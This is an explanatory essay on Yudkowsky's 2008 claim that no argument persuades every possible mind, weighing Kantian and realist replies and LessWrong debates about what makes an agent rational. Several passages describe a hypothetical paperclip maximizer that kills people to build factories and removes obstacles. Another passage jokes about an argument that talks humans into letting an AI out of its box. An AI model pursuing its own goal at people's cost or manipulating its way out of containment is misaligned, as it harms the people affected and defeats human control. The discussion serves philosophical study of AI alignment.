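# The Reply That Moral Arguments Need Only Move Rational Agents

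## What did Yudkowsky claim in 2008 about arguments and possible minds?

A universally compelling argument is one that every possible mind would accept. In June 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that no such argument exists, in ethics or in any other subject. His concern was practical, because if some possible minds would reject every argument for treating people well, the builders of a powerful machine cannot count on it to discover morality for itself and act accordingly. Critics sympathetic to Immanuel Kant, or to the idea that there are moral facts, answered that this was trivially true and beside the point, because morality is meant to have authority only over rational agents. The strength of that answer depends on what "rational" includes, and the dispute over this has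 drawn on a good deal of older moral philosophy.

Yudkowsky made the claim in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, a blog post from 26 June 2008. The post is part of a long series on metaethics, the branch of philosophy that asks what moral claims mean and whether any are true.

### A machine that only wants paperclips

The standard example in this debate is a machine whose only goal is paperclips. LessWrong's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* credits Yudkowsky with first raising it on a futurist mailing list. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which describes a superintelligence, far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on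 AI, gives the exact rule: given two actions whose consequences the machine has evaluated, it always prefers the one it expects to lead to more paperclips.

Paperclips are this machine's final goal, meaning the thing it pursues for its own sake. Someone who takes a bus to a concert wants the ride as a means to hearing the music, and probably wants the music for its own sake. The machine may learn metallurgy, economics and human psychology to a very high standard, but only as a means to making paperclips.

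The paperclip maximizer will also keep its goal. Bostrom's reason is that an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time, and turning itself into a machine that wants something else would lead to fewer paperclips. He limits the point to agents with a clearly identifiable top goal, and doubts that humans have one. To the paperclip maximizer, a moral argument amounts to a proposal to make fewer paperclips, however well it follows the reasoning.

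### Counting minds

On 25 June, the day before the main post, Yudkowsky published *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), which describes a map of all possible minds with humanity as a tiny dot on it. He argued that, unlike humans, who share one brain architecture, possible AIs have no common architecture, and two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia. He advised against sentences that begin "all minds" or "no minds".

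Yudkowsky supports that advice with a counting argument. He considers only the minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less, a bit being a single yes-or-no choice. There are two to the power of a trillion different descriptions of that maximum length, a number about 300 billion digits long. A generalisation of the form "every mind m has property X" fails if even one of these minds lacks X, so it has, in his phrase, "two to the trillionth chances to be false". A claim of the form "some mind has property X" has equally many chances to be true. If X is the property of accepting some argument A, then very probably some mind in this space does not accept A, however convincing it seems to us.

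This consideration is suggestive but not a proof, and Yudkowsky's wording ("This would seem to argue") is suitably cautious. A generalisation that holds for a reason is not likely to fail just because it has many chances to. For example, "Every mind in this space has a description no longer than a trillion bits" has just as many chances to be false, yet it is true of every mind in the space. Yudkowsky's earlier post had left room for such cases by claiming that some possible mind has *almost* any given property that is logically consistent. Someone who thought that accepting A was part of being a mind would not be persuaded by the number of descriptions, many of which may not describe minds at all.

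### The little grey man

Yudkowsky's case depends more on the construction argument, which explains how to build a mind that dissents. Its premise is that minds are physical systems, so every belief, conclusion and decision is an event in some mechanism. In his example, a transistor in a mind outputs +3 volts at time T, and this output is the mind's assent to a persuasive argument. He then describes a nearly identical system with a trapdoor under the transistor. At time T a little grey man climbs out and sets the output to −3 volts, which is dissent. The builders put the grey man there, and nothing in the system breaks any physical law. An argument that convinced *every* mind would need some further force to stop him. Yudkowsky pictures this force as a little blue woman whom nobody built, who appears from nowhere and strangles the grey man because the argument is so compelling.

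Yudkowsky blames the appeal of such arguments on the idea that the mind is a ghost in the machine, with a core of reasonableness that reviews its own program and overrules the bad parts. He objects that an AI is its code, rather than something that receives the code as advice.

A commenter on the original post objected to the trick. The commenter imagined a computer copy of themselves, plus a gadget that detects the question "is the sky blue?" and resets the copy to the state the commenter was once in after hearing "is the sky green?". The commenter would call the copy a mind and the gadget something outside it. That seems a fair complaint about the grey man taken literally, since he looks more like a jammed output than a mind's disagreement. It has much less force against the paperclip machine, because the indifference runs through the machine's whole design and no separate part intercepts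 a verdict that the rest of the system was about to reach. Yudkowsky had also anticipated a cruder version of the complaint, and in the earlier post he mocked people who say that whatever fails to think their way is "by definition" not a mind.

### Where the compulsion sits

Yudkowsky concluded from the construction that "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them, which is the line people quote most often. He explained the idea better five days later in *Created Already In Motion* (2008), using a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. In it, a tortoise grants Achilles two premises, A and B, but declines to draw the conclusion Z. Achilles gets the tortoise to grant a further premise, that if A and B are true then Z must be true, but the tortoise still does not draw Z. Achilles can keep adding such premises forever.

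The tortoise lacks the habit of adding Z to its beliefs once it holds A, B and the conditional. Another premise would not supply this habit, because a habit is something a mind does rather than a sentence it stores. Yudkowsky calls this a "dynamic". A rock has no such dynamics, so no argument can start one in it, and a mind has to come into existence with some already running. Carroll's argument is still valid, since Z follows from A and B, but whether someone who hears A and B comes to believe Z depends on how the hearer works.

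Yudkowsky meant his 2008 claim to cover mathematics and science as well as ethics. The blog post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* (2013) complains that people were citing it as a decisive refutation of moral realism. Yudkowsky's own example is a barrel from which someone has drawn four red balls and one white. By Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next ball is red, after r reds in n draws, is (r + 1)/(n + 2), here 5/7. Yudkowsky points out that another mind can follow the laws of probability just as strictly and get 2/7, because it began with different beliefs about the barrel. One such mind would be certain from the start that the barrel held six balls of each colour and that drawn balls are not put back, so it would conclude that two of the remaining seven are red.

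Yudkowsky argues that such differences can't be settled by asking what a reasoner with no assumptions would conclude, because a mind stripped of every assumption would be a rock and couldn't reason at all. He concludes that wherever validity, justification or objectivity come from, they can't come from an argument that would persuade "all physically possible minds". But he allows that some arguments might move any neurologically intact human being.

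### Two hopes about AI

He aimed all this at two groups. One consists of people who believe they have found a moral principle that any sufficiently advanced AI must accept, so that nobody need program it in. Yudkowsky names the novelist John C. Wright, whose science-fiction trilogy contains, by his account, tens of pages setting out a morality that must persuade any AI. The other group claims no such principle. These people hope that an AI left perfectly free, without the constraints of flawed humans who want servants, will arrive at virtue unaided, perhaps at virtues no human has thought of. He finds this motive less tainted, and he lists his own 1996 self among those who had it. (He treats as a different mistake the idea of programming one grand principle into the machine and stopping there.)

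In the comments, a reader posting as Roko proposed giving an AI extensive knowledge of what humans think is right and wrong, then letting it work out who is correct. Yudkowsky asked what code the AI would be running when it made that judgment, and where that code had come from. Roko answered that some code would be running, but that if we could already say what it was, the AI would not be smarter than we are. Both remarks seem right. The designers of a mind may be unable to foresee its moral conclusions, but those conclusions will still depend on what they built.

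### What he did not deny

Near the beginning of his 2008 post, Yudkowsky describes people who fear that if some mind can never be persuaded that the sky is blue, then "the sky is blue" must be mere personal opinion. He thinks this fear is misplaced, both about the color of the sky and about the wrongness of murder, so the post is not an attack on morality, although it is easy to read as one.

*The Meaning of Right* (29 July 2008) sets out his positive view. He says people use "right" to mean a particular and enormously complicated standard, which includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy, whether they control their own lives, and much else that nobody could write down in full. He compares this to a mind that automatically sees groups of objects by their remainder after division by five. A group of 17 has no physical tag marking it as a "two", but it is still true that 17 leaves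 a remainder of 2.

The standard applies to an action or a situation, regardless of what any particular person approves of. So if someone slipped Yudkowsky a pill that made him want to kill, killing would still be wrong; he would just have stopped acting on what is right. Similarly, when three people find a pie and one insists on having all of it, failing to convince that person does not change what a fair division is. Yudkowsky mentions the paperclip machine again in this post, calling it "not the sort of mind that would be moved by a moral argument". He takes this to be a fact about the machine that does not weaken the argument.

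Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) notes that "Nigel has a moral obligation to keep his promise" purports to report a fact, just as "Nyx is a black cat" does. Realists hold that some claims of the first kind are true. Yudkowsky holds that too, and his pill example makes rightness independent of what he or anyone else comes to believe. But he also says morality has no source outside humanity, and some realists want more independence than that. Whether that makes him a realist matters less here than the encyclopedia's point that disagreement alone is no objection to realism. People disagree about plenty of subjects in which nobody doubts that there are facts.

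### Reason and motive

The critics' reply depends on a stronger claim than realism. Moral rationalism is the view that, in the philosopher Chris Zarpentine's words, "moral requirements are rational requirements", so a fully rational agent would comply with them. If a borrower promised to repay a friend on Friday and has the money but decides to keep it, a realist can say that this is wrong without saying that it is irrational. A rationalist adds that the borrower has reasoned badly, somewhat like a traveller who wants to catch the nine o'clock train and sets out at ten.

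Whether the borrower has reasoned badly depends on what "rational" means. Thin rationality consists of having coherent beliefs and preferences, learning from evidence, and choosing effective means to one's ends. A competent swindler who keeps accurate books, learns from failed schemes, and chooses victims well has it. Thick rationality adds responsiveness to reasons that do not depend on one's ends, including moral reasons. A thickly rational person would see a pensioner's loss of her savings as a reason to drop the scheme, regardless of their own ends. The paperclip machine is highly rational in the thin sense but, by design, not in the thick sense. The mind with the grey man inside may lack even thin rationality if it follows an argument all the way and then denies the conclusion.

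Motivational internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is necessarily motivated, at least somewhat, to do it. Externalism denies this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) contrasts promises with medicine. People who decide that they ought to keep a promise ordinarily feel some pull towards keeping it, and lose that pull if they change their minds. The belief that an antibiotic will cure an infection moves only someone who has the infection and wants to be rid of it, or thinks it ought to be treated. Externalists think a moral belief is like the belief about the antibiotic, because it motivates only in combination with some desire. Internalists say the pull comes with the judgment itself, though depression or weakness of will can defeat it. David Hume's followers hold that no belief moves anyone without a desire, which suits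 externalism, although some internalists accept it too.

Yudkowsky's follow-up post in effect offers a test case, using the invented word "fuzzle". A machine believes that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks. It does nothing unless its makers also built it to do whatever it labels fuzzle. If "fuzzle" is replaced with "right", an externalist will say that the machine knows what is right but has no motivation to do it. An internalist will say that a label that does not motivate action was never a moral judgment, and that the machine has at most learned which things humans *call* right. Both descriptions predict that the machine will behave in exactly the same way, leaving the toddler on the tracks.

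Externalists and internalists disagree about what a machine that wants only paperclips could know about morality. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could do it better than humans, and that its designers would have to choose its original motivations. An externalist can accept both statements and imagine a paperclip machine that is the best moral philosopher on Earth. An internalist who accepts them has to explain how the machine could sincerely reach all those moral verdicts and still want only paperclips.

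## Is it trivial that no argument persuades every possible mind?

According to the triviality objection, nobody serious ever held that arguments persuade every possible mind, so Yudkowsky refuted no one by denying it. A reader raised this objection in the 2008 comments on his post *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, asking who in the world, "not made of straw", denies that irrational minds are possible, given that we come across them every day. The reader thought a more sensible opponent would say that some arguments would compel any *sufficiently rational* mind.

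Other readers of the post took a similar line. One thought Yudkowsky was jousting with Kant, who held that reason leads to a categorical imperative, meaning a requirement that binds a rational agent whatever it happens to want. Another wrote that people who call an argument universally compelling only mean that it compels rational minds. In this reader's view Yudkowsky changed the subject when he switched to talking about physical systems, because physical systems in general aren't minds, let alone rational ones. (The reader added that moral realism might still be false for other reasons.)

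The most careful version came in May 2013 from a commenter on the forum LessWrong who knew the Kantian position well but did not hold it. The commenter pointed out that calling an argument "compelling" can mean that it would persuade anyone who heard it, whatever they believed beforehand. Nobody of significance, the commenter said, has ever claimed this for a moral argument. The word can also mean what Kantians say about the categorical imperative, that every mind is committed to it, even minds that irrationally refuse to accept it.

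The objection came up again that autumn, when someone presented Yudkowsky's post to a LessWrong commenter as a decisive refutation of moral realism. The commenter answered that no realist thinks arguments can compel the insane or the very unintelligent. Realists need only hold that suitably motivated and equipped people can discover moral truths, much as they discover mathematical ones. In November another reader distinguished arguments that could convince even a rock from arguments that could persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. This reader drew the distinction without siding with Kant, and thought that the evidence for relativity would persuade any such mind but that no argument would bring a sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer to value life or justice.

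### Three claims

People on both sides were running together three claims, which need separate names:

- The *all-minds claim*: some argument persuades every possible mind.
- The *rational-minds claim*: some argument persuades every rational mind.
- The *commitment claim*: some argument rationally commits every rational mind to its conclusion.

An argument persuades a mind when it causes that mind to accept its conclusion. Rational commitment is a normative relation, which holds if rejecting the conclusion would involve inconsistency or some other failure of reason, whether or not the mind accepts it.

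Suppose a bookkeeper's ledger shows assets of £400,000 and debts of £450,000. She is committed to the conclusion that the debts exceed the assets by £50,000, even if she hasn't done the subtraction, or has done it and refuses to believe the answer because she would lose her job over it. Persuasion can also happen without commitment. A salesman may wear a customer down until she sincerely believes that a car is a bargain, though nothing she knew or heard supports this. Yudkowsky's joke about having an argument that makes any neurologically intact human let an AI out of its box is about this kind of persuasion, since such an argument could work on everyone and still be a bad one.

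Susanna Rinard, in *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, gives an example of rational commitment from outside ethics. An external-world skeptic holds that nobody knows anything about the world outside their own mind. Rinard argues, from premises a skeptic could accept, that this is not rational to believe, because it commits the skeptic to more extreme forms of skepticism and finally to believing some proposition while also believing that they shouldn't believe it. Rinard hopes to show how someone could rationally persuade a skeptic. But a skeptic who simply ignores the argument has not refuted it. If the argument is sound, that skeptic is being irrational, however many skeptics change their minds.

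A toy world with ten minds, seven of them rational, shows how the three claims differ. All seven rational minds accept a certain argument, and one of the other three, a machine with a little grey man inside, rejects it. The argument therefore persuades every rational mind but not every mind. Now suppose the argument is a proof ten thousand lines long. One of the seven reasons soundly but has a small memory, loses track halfway through and stays unconvinced. The argument no longer persuades every rational mind, but it can still commit all seven to its conclusion, because the conclusion follows from what each of them already believes.

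If the all-minds claim were true, the rational-minds claim would also be true, since rational minds are minds. But rejecting the all-minds claim doesn't refute either of the other two claims. An argument could persuade every rational mind without committing any of them to its conclusion, if they all shared a bias that reason permits but does not require.

### The counting argument

Yudkowsky used his counting argument against the all-minds claim. The critic of May 2013 restated it as a short inference: any generalisation over all minds is very unlikely to be true; the claim that a moral argument is universally compelling is such a generalisation; so that claim is very unlikely to be true. The critic first objected that the opening premise is itself a generalisation over minds, and so by its own standard is very unlikely to be true. Others correctly replied that the premise generalises over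 *statements* about minds, and the critic dropped the objection.

The critic's next objection, a better one, was that what is true of most arguments may not be true of the one Kantians offer. Of the 168 primes below 1,000, 167 are odd, so someone who draws one at random can be more than 99 per cent sure of getting an odd number. But it would be silly to tell someone who has 2 in front of them that it is probably odd. Similarly, Kantians did not pick their argument at random from all the arguments there are, and they give reasons for thinking it special.

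A defender of Yudkowsky agreed that the count doesn't refute the existence of universally compelling arguments. The defender said it only means that nobody should believe they have one without a good reason. That seems right, and this weaker point is still useful. Anyone can easily check that 2 is even, but philosophers have disagreed for more than two centuries about whether Kant's argument works.

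The count is an even weaker objection to the rational-minds claim. Many chances to fail matter only if they are at least partly independent, and they are not if being rational itself leads a mind to accept the argument.

Suppose that each rational mind has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a certain argument, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all of them accept it shrinks quickly as the number of minds grows, and for 100 minds it is about 0.6 per cent.

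Suppose instead that there is a 90 per cent chance that accepting the argument is part of being rational, in which case every rational mind accepts it. There is a 10 per cent chance that reason leaves the matter open, in which case each mind independently has a 50 per cent chance of accepting it. Any single mind still has a 95 per cent chance of accepting the argument (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5), but the chance that all of them accept it hardly depends on how many there are.

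| Number of rational minds | Chance that all accept, if independent | Chance that all accept, if rationality may require it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 90% |
| 1,000 | about 5 in 10²³ | 90% |

The 90 per cent is only for illustration. Someone who doubts that reason requires any moral conclusion might put it at 1 per cent, and would then get an answer of about 1 per cent for any large number of minds. In both cases the answer hardly depends on how many minds there are. It depends on a person's prior opinion about whether rationality requires the conclusion, which is what the two sides already disagreed about.

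Some readers also doubted that there are as many kinds of possible minds as Yudkowsky suggested. Phil Goetz objected in the 2008 comments that Yudkowsky was using "mind" to mean something like any computable function. Goetz took a mind to be a control program that an agent uses to get things done in the real world. Far fewer designs will work if the mind must also look after itself and live among other minds or compete with them for resources. He thought that sufficiently intelligent AIs might even vary less than humans do. Another commenter recalled that leading AI researchers once considered symbolic logic the most promising place to look for artificial minds, and said that this very large space probably contains no minds at all. These doubts about the number of possible minds are reasonable, but they don't save the claim that an argument could persuade all of them, because a single mind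 that isn't persuaded is enough to refute it.

### Is the mind with the grey man inside still rational?

The construction argument provides that dissenter, and the May 2013 discussion produced an even simpler one than the grey man. If you copy any mind and add a last step that reverses its verdict on whether something is true, whatever persuades the original will fail to persuade the copy.

This refutes the claim that some argument persuades every possible mind, as long as the altered system counts as a mind. But the same method works on any argument, from Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes to a horoscope, so the existence of a dissenter is no evidence that a particular moral argument is bad.

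A dissenting mind is a counterexample to the rational-minds claim only if it is rational. Suppose the mind with the grey man inside is 90 per cent confident that A is true, and 90 per cent confident that if A is true then Z is true. (Read the conditional as ruling out only the case where A is true and Z is false.) Each belief has at most a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, so there is at least an 80 per cent chance that both are right, and if both are right then Z is true. The laws of probability therefore require at least 80 per cent confidence in Z. If the grey man sets that confidence to 10 per cent, the mind violates those laws and so is not a rational dissenter.

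A bookmaker can now take this mind's money without risk. The mind thinks 90p is a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if A is true, and the same for a ticket that pays £1 if the conditional is true. It will also accept 10p for promising to pay £1 if Z is true. After these three deals it is £1.70 down. Whichever of the four ways A and Z turn out, its tickets bring in at most £1 after subtracting what it owes on Z, so it loses at least 70p.

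Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book, and they commonly treat being open to one as a sign of incoherence. (One of the 2008 commenters wanted to replace the word "correct" with the absence of Dutch books.) By that standard this mind lacks even thin rationality, and someone who claims only to persuade rational minds does not need to persuade it.

A cleverer grey man would also change the mind's confidence in A. If he lowered it to 20 per cent and left the conditional at 90 per cent, then 10 per cent confidence in Z would be coherent, and the bookmaker could not guarantee a profit. As a 2008 commenter observed, anyone can reject the conclusion of a valid argument by denying a premise. The builders could also leave out the grey man and give the mind little confidence in A from the start.

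This dissenter is a problem for the rational-minds claim, at least if "rational" means thinly rational. The same method produces a dissenter for any argument with a premise that a coherent mind can doubt, and most everyday moral arguments have one. "You promised, and people ought to keep their promises" does not persuade a mind that never believed the second part. But Kant wanted an argument whose premises any rational agent must accept, and the construction argument does not show that no such argument exists.

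The word "sufficiently" in the original objection also causes trouble. One reader, who called Yudkowsky's point utterly trivial, noted that it covers even minds that are generally rational and fail only in one specific case, such as when a particular person makes a particular argument. A machine might pass 999 out of a thousand tests of good reasoning and fail the last because of the grey man. If that machine counts as sufficiently rational, then for any argument, some sufficiently rational mind could reject it. Defenders of the rational-minds claim must therefore mean minds that are rational throughout, or at least on the matter at hand, and they still have to explain what such rationality involves without just listing the conclusions it would lead to.

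Someone can expect every rational mind to accept a certain argument without invoking Yudkowsky's little blue woman, the force that appears from nowhere to make every mind agree. A commenter asked what would change if she had a legitimate cause too. She would then be a part that the builders had put in, and only some minds would contain her. Every working calculator gives 12 for 7 + 5, and explaining why requires no outside force. Someone can build a calculator that gives 13, but it is faulty. Likewise, a person who expects every rational mind to accept an argument may mean only that whatever makes a mind rational would also lead it to accept the argument.

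The construction argument does not refute the commitment claim. The grey man changes what the mind accepts, but as long as the mind is 90 per cent confident in A and in the conditional, it is committed to at least 80 per cent confidence in Z. We can say it has gone wrong only because it still has that commitment. Lewis Carroll's tortoise, which grants the premises but never draws the conclusion, is in much the same position.

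None of this shows that the commitment claim is true of any moral argument. When asked to explain commitment in different words, the critic of May 2013 proposed that an argument is universally compelling if no mind with coherent beliefs has reasons to reject it. A mind could then think the argument false only by believing a contradiction. Someone replied that a mind might start out convinced that the argument is wrong and be willing to give up anything that conflicts with this, including logic and the laws of probability. That reply fails as it stands, because a mind that gives up logic does not have coherent beliefs. But it would work against any argument that a mind can reject by giving up only optional beliefs, as the machine with little confidence in A does. So on the critic's definition, an argument is universally compelling only if denying its conclusion is contradictory whatever else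 one believes. Theorems of logic meet that standard, but it is very demanding for a conclusion about how to treat other people.

### Did anyone hold the view?

The first reply to the "straw" comment in 2008 admitted that few people, if any, would say their arguments should convince absolutely anyone, but said that most people argue as though their arguments should. This is a fair description of many moral arguments and a good reason to write the post. It is a weak answer to Kant, though, because Kantians can say that an argument binds everyone while fully expecting some people to ignore it.

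Yudkowsky had also named real people he was arguing against. Besides Wright, he lists Marc Geddes among those who think any AI must reach their great moral principle. Among those who merely hope that a free AI will find virtue, he lists John K. Clark and, with a question mark, Richard Hollerith. However, he describes the first group as dreaming of commands that no *sufficiently advanced* mind can disobey, which is closer to the rational-minds claim than to the all-minds claim. A jammed transistor is therefore a poor answer to them, and the paperclip maximizer is a much better one because it is advanced by any ordinary measure.

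James Andrix held a view of this kind in the comments. He thought that any rational and sufficiently intelligent AI with no other goals would adopt a certain great moral principle. The principle was, roughly, to increase one's ability to think about morality, since this helps with almost any goal one might later adopt. Andrix did not think it would make an AI safe, and said the AI might decide to eat us and turn us into efficient brains. His claim is already limited to rational minds, as the triviality objection requires, so the grey man doesn't refute it.

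Hollerith also replied, agreeing that it is foolish to launch an AI intending it to figure out morality afterwards, because its creators still have to make a real moral choice. Hollerith admitted to probably missing this defect in an early text of Yudkowsky's until reading the post. So a point can be trivial once stated and still be missed by people who have thought hard about the subject.

An exchange from 2013 is harder to interpret. A reader who wished there were universally compelling arguments in ethics was astonished to hear that mathematics and science had none either. Someone explained that it is easy to program a computer to print "2 + 2 = 5", and that no argument will change what it prints. The reply was that you can't persuade rocks either, and that this was a bit of a straw man. The reader may have overlooked something obvious, but it seems at least as likely that they had been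 thinking of rational minds all along.

The trivial claim that no argument persuades every possible mind may also be the one that matters to someone building an AI. A machine that no argument persuades to spare people will not spare them, even if it is rationally committed to doing so. This is a reason to care about persuasion, so the triviality objection does not defeat Yudkowsky's practical worry. Nor does it defeat Kant's view, which was about what reason requires.

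In the May 2013 discussion, the defender eventually granted that Yudkowsky's original argument is trivial, and suggested that this might be why Yudkowsky spent so few words on it. The defender then argued that the burden of proof is on anyone who says that all minds are rationally committed to some argument. That person must first explain "committed" and "reasons" in terms that others can test, and the defender doubted that there was any interesting way to do it.

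The demand is fair, because the commitment claim is that a certain kind of argument exists, and its supporters should produce it. People who cite the 2008 post against Kant or moral realism also need to justify the step from a fact about persuasion to a conclusion about what is true or what reason requires, which the post does not do. The critic accepted that Kantians had to explain what they meant, but added that their failure to do so would not make it likely that no such argument exists.

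## Who counts as a rational agent, and can the answer avoid circularity?

Anyone who says that morality binds all rational agents has to define "rational" without appealing to whether an agent accepts the argument. The LessWrong commenter Said Achmiz raised this problem in November 2013, in the discussion under *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*. Another reader had said that some arguments would persuade any sufficiently sane and intelligent mind. Achmiz suspected that "sufficiently sane" just meant having whatever features the arguments need to work, such as following modus ponens (inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B"). If so, people could defend any argument by declaring that whoever rejects it isn't a mind.

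Achmiz gave the example of a mind that does not agree that ice cream is delicious. Someone who thinks every mind must agree could find the feature that makes ice cream taste good to us, notice that this mind lacks it, and conclude that we can hardly call it a mind.

One reply was that it isn't viciously circular to say that whatever meets all the criteria for being an X is an X. That is true, but Achmiz was objecting to how the criteria are chosen. A school can reasonably define a good pupil as one who passes the exam, but it can't boast that all its good pupils passed if the teachers wrote the exam after deciding whom to pass.

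A better reply came from a commenter, TheAncientGeek, who pointed out that we could judge a mind by inspecting its code instead of its answers. If it seems to have everything a good reasoner needs and our arguments still don't convince it, "it may well be we who are wrong". Achmiz jokingly asked how to inspect the code of the minds around him. That is a fair practical objection, but TheAncientGeek's test, unlike the ice cream definition, could show that the argument fails. A definition of "rational" is useful to a Kantian only if its wording leaves open whether a rational mind could reject morality.

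People offered several definitions that year, in the November thread and in the earlier discussion in May.

### Coherent minds

The commenter who made the Kantian case in May required only that a rational agent have coherent beliefs. This requirement does not mention morality, and many strange minds meet it. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* repeats Yudkowsky's example of an urn of ten balls. A mind is certain that a monkey filled the urn, and that each ball independently had a one in four chance of being red. It then draws three balls, all red. A mind that had started out thinking that every number of red balls from zero to ten was equally likely would now put the chance of a fourth red at 4/5. The first mind still puts it at 1/4, and would do so even after nine reds in a row, because it believes each ball's color is independent of the others.

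This mind has made no arithmetic error, and if a monkey really had filled the urn that way, 1/4 would be the right answer. But a mind that treated all its experience like this would never learn anything, even though it would be coherent.

The paperclip maximizer can be coherent too. Given plans that would produce 10, 20 and 30 paperclips, it prefers 30 to 20, 20 to 10, and 30 to 10, so its preferences don't form a cycle. It can also want paperclips without believing a contradiction.

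The critic's opponent in May made this point more generally. Whether a mind accepts a conclusion depends on its priors, the beliefs it held before seeing the evidence, and a mind with unusual enough priors can reject any conclusion. Another commenter imagined an agent that sees a coin land heads a hundred times and becomes more confident that the next toss will be tails. Someone answered that, *given* particular priors, there is an objectively right direction to revise beliefs. That is correct, but as Yudkowsky's barrel of balls showed, the laws of probability put few limits on a mind's priors, so coherence does little to determine which conclusions it accepts.

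The critic answered that some commitments come with having a mind at all, whatever its priors, and gave the example of the law of non-contradiction, which says that a statement and its denial are never both true. If the law is false, some contradiction is true. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, including the law itself, so the law is true even if it is false. The opponent asked how anyone could be certain of following this reasoning correctly, since a person with a concussion might feel equally sure that "if bananas then clocks" made sense.

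The worry about concussion is a good reason not to be completely certain of anything, but the critic's claim was about what a mind is committed to, not how confident it should feel. A bigger problem is that the proof relies on the rule that everything follows from a contradiction. Philosophers who accept some contradictions, such as Graham Priest, reject that rule. The critic also conceded that this definition makes the law of non-contradiction trivially binding, since a mind with coherent beliefs is one that avoids contradictions. So the example does show that a mind can have commitments it did not choose, but it gives no reason to think that "do not kill people for their iron" is one of them. To show that, someone would have to find a contradiction in the paperclip maximizer's position, which Kantians say they can do.

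### Minds that morality applies to

In the same discussion, an opponent described a "mind" consisting of one line of code that prints the number 3. No input will make it print that tube-feeding chickens is immoral. The critic replied that this would disturb no Kantian, because Kantians make their claim only about minds capable of behavior that we can evaluate morally, even if these are a tiny fraction of all possible minds.

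The opponent liked that this definition avoided a long argument about consciousness, but noted that nobody had defined "morality". That is a serious gap, because the definition depends on morality. We can't pick out the minds whose behavior is open to moral evaluation without some idea of what morality is, just as we can't pick out the people with taxable income without knowing some tax law.

It is also unclear whether the paperclip maximizer belongs. If evaluating behavior morally means calling its results good or bad, then the machine is included, but so is the one-line program if it controls a chicken feeder. If it means holding the agent answerable, many people would exclude a toddler, and they would disagree about the machine. Someone who thinks an agent is answerable only if it can respond to moral reasons will exclude the paperclip maximizer, and their morality will then not bind the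 agent we were worried about. The opponent added that some minds might evaluate moral behavior very well without caring about morality at all.

No moral conclusion follows on either reading, because the definition only limits who a moral argument has to move and doesn't supply the argument.

The critic also attributed a better version to Kant, on which the argument binds every mind *capable of action*. This criterion does not mention morality, and the paperclip maximizer seems to meet it, since it chooses between plans and carries them out. This version would give the Kantian what they want if acting commits an agent to moral requirements, but that is what the Kantian argument has to establish.

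### Minds that draw true conclusions

Tyrrell_McAllister, another commenter in the November thread, answered Achmiz by proposing that a mind is sufficiently sane and intelligent if it has enough of a tendency to draw true conclusions from a wide enough variety of evidence. The definition does not mention modus ponens, but we expect any such mind to use the rule because we believe the rule leads to true conclusions. Tyrrell_McAllister also considered an impossible world in which modus ponens failed, and said that a sane mind there would not follow it.

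This is a good answer to the ice cream charge because it picks out minds by how well they reach the truth, and we could be wrong about which rules help with that. The mind that believes in the monkey fails the test if it treats everything the way it treats the urn, and so does a mind that expects the opposite of whatever has happened so far. But the word "enough" leaves room for blind spots. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that a mind could do well in general and still be unmoved by any argument on one question, such as whether the Earth is only a few thousand years old.

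Someone asked whether the paperclip maximizer, which LessWrong commenters call Clippy, is insufficiently sane if it fails to draw true conclusions about morality. The reply was that Clippy knows what is moral but doesn't care. Another commenter objected that one could equally say that a creationist knows the facts but doesn't care. But a creationist has a false belief about where the Earth came from, which may lead to bad predictions, for instance about bacteria becoming resistant to antibiotics.

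One commenter considered what false belief Clippy might have. Clippy might think that the English word "moral" means "good for making paperclips", or that covering the planet in paperclips would be good for living things. A clever machine would soon correct either mistake. But if Clippy knows what people mean by the word, knows that its factories will kill them, and builds the factories anyway, it has no obvious false belief.

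A moral realist can say that this leaves something out. Perhaps it is also true that Clippy *has a reason* not to build the factories, and a machine that denies this is wrong about something. If so, a machine that is good enough at finding truths should come to believe it, provided that evidence or reflection can reveal it. The definition would then take us as far as moral belief, though only with the help of a realism that someone would have to defend separately. It would not take us to moral action, because a machine that accepted the truth about its reasons and built the factories anyway would have drawn all the right conclusions. (A motivational internalist would deny that such a machine sincerely held the moral belief.)

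### Minds that function

A commenter called dspeyer suggested leaving out minds that could not survive. For example, a mind that wants to stay alive and knows that a certain drink would kill it might conclude that it should have the drink. It would soon die and no longer be a mind. If we look only at minds that can function in a moderately complex environment, dspeyer said, there are universally compelling arguments after all, at least in mathematics. The proposed test was that a functioning mind with something like desires gets what it wants more often than it would if it did not want it.

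This definition is independent of morality, and we can test whether something meets it by observing its effects on the world. But a paperclip maximizer meets it easily, which is a problem for the Kantian. When someone asked why a paperclip maximizer should count if rocks and minds that reason backwards do not, another reader suggested letting one into the solar system and watching. It would soon make a lot of paperclips, and if you put obstacles in its way, it would remove them and go on to make even more.

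Another commenter proposed counting as a rational agent anything effective enough in the real world to threaten one's values, and admitted that this would include the flu virus. Someone was told that the virus hadn't been wrong about anything so far after jokingly asking how the project to teach it mathematics was going.

The definition doesn't even guarantee agreement about facts, because many people benefit from ignoring good arguments, such as those for true but unpopular claims. Kaj Sotala quoted Upton Sinclair's remark that it is hard to get a man to understand something when his job depends on his not understanding it. A reader asked how any working mind could get by while ignoring modus ponens, and others answered that it could ignore the rule only occasionally, or deny a premise instead. The poison drinker dies because it applies its bad logic to poison, and it might live to old age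 if it applied that logic only to the age of the Earth.

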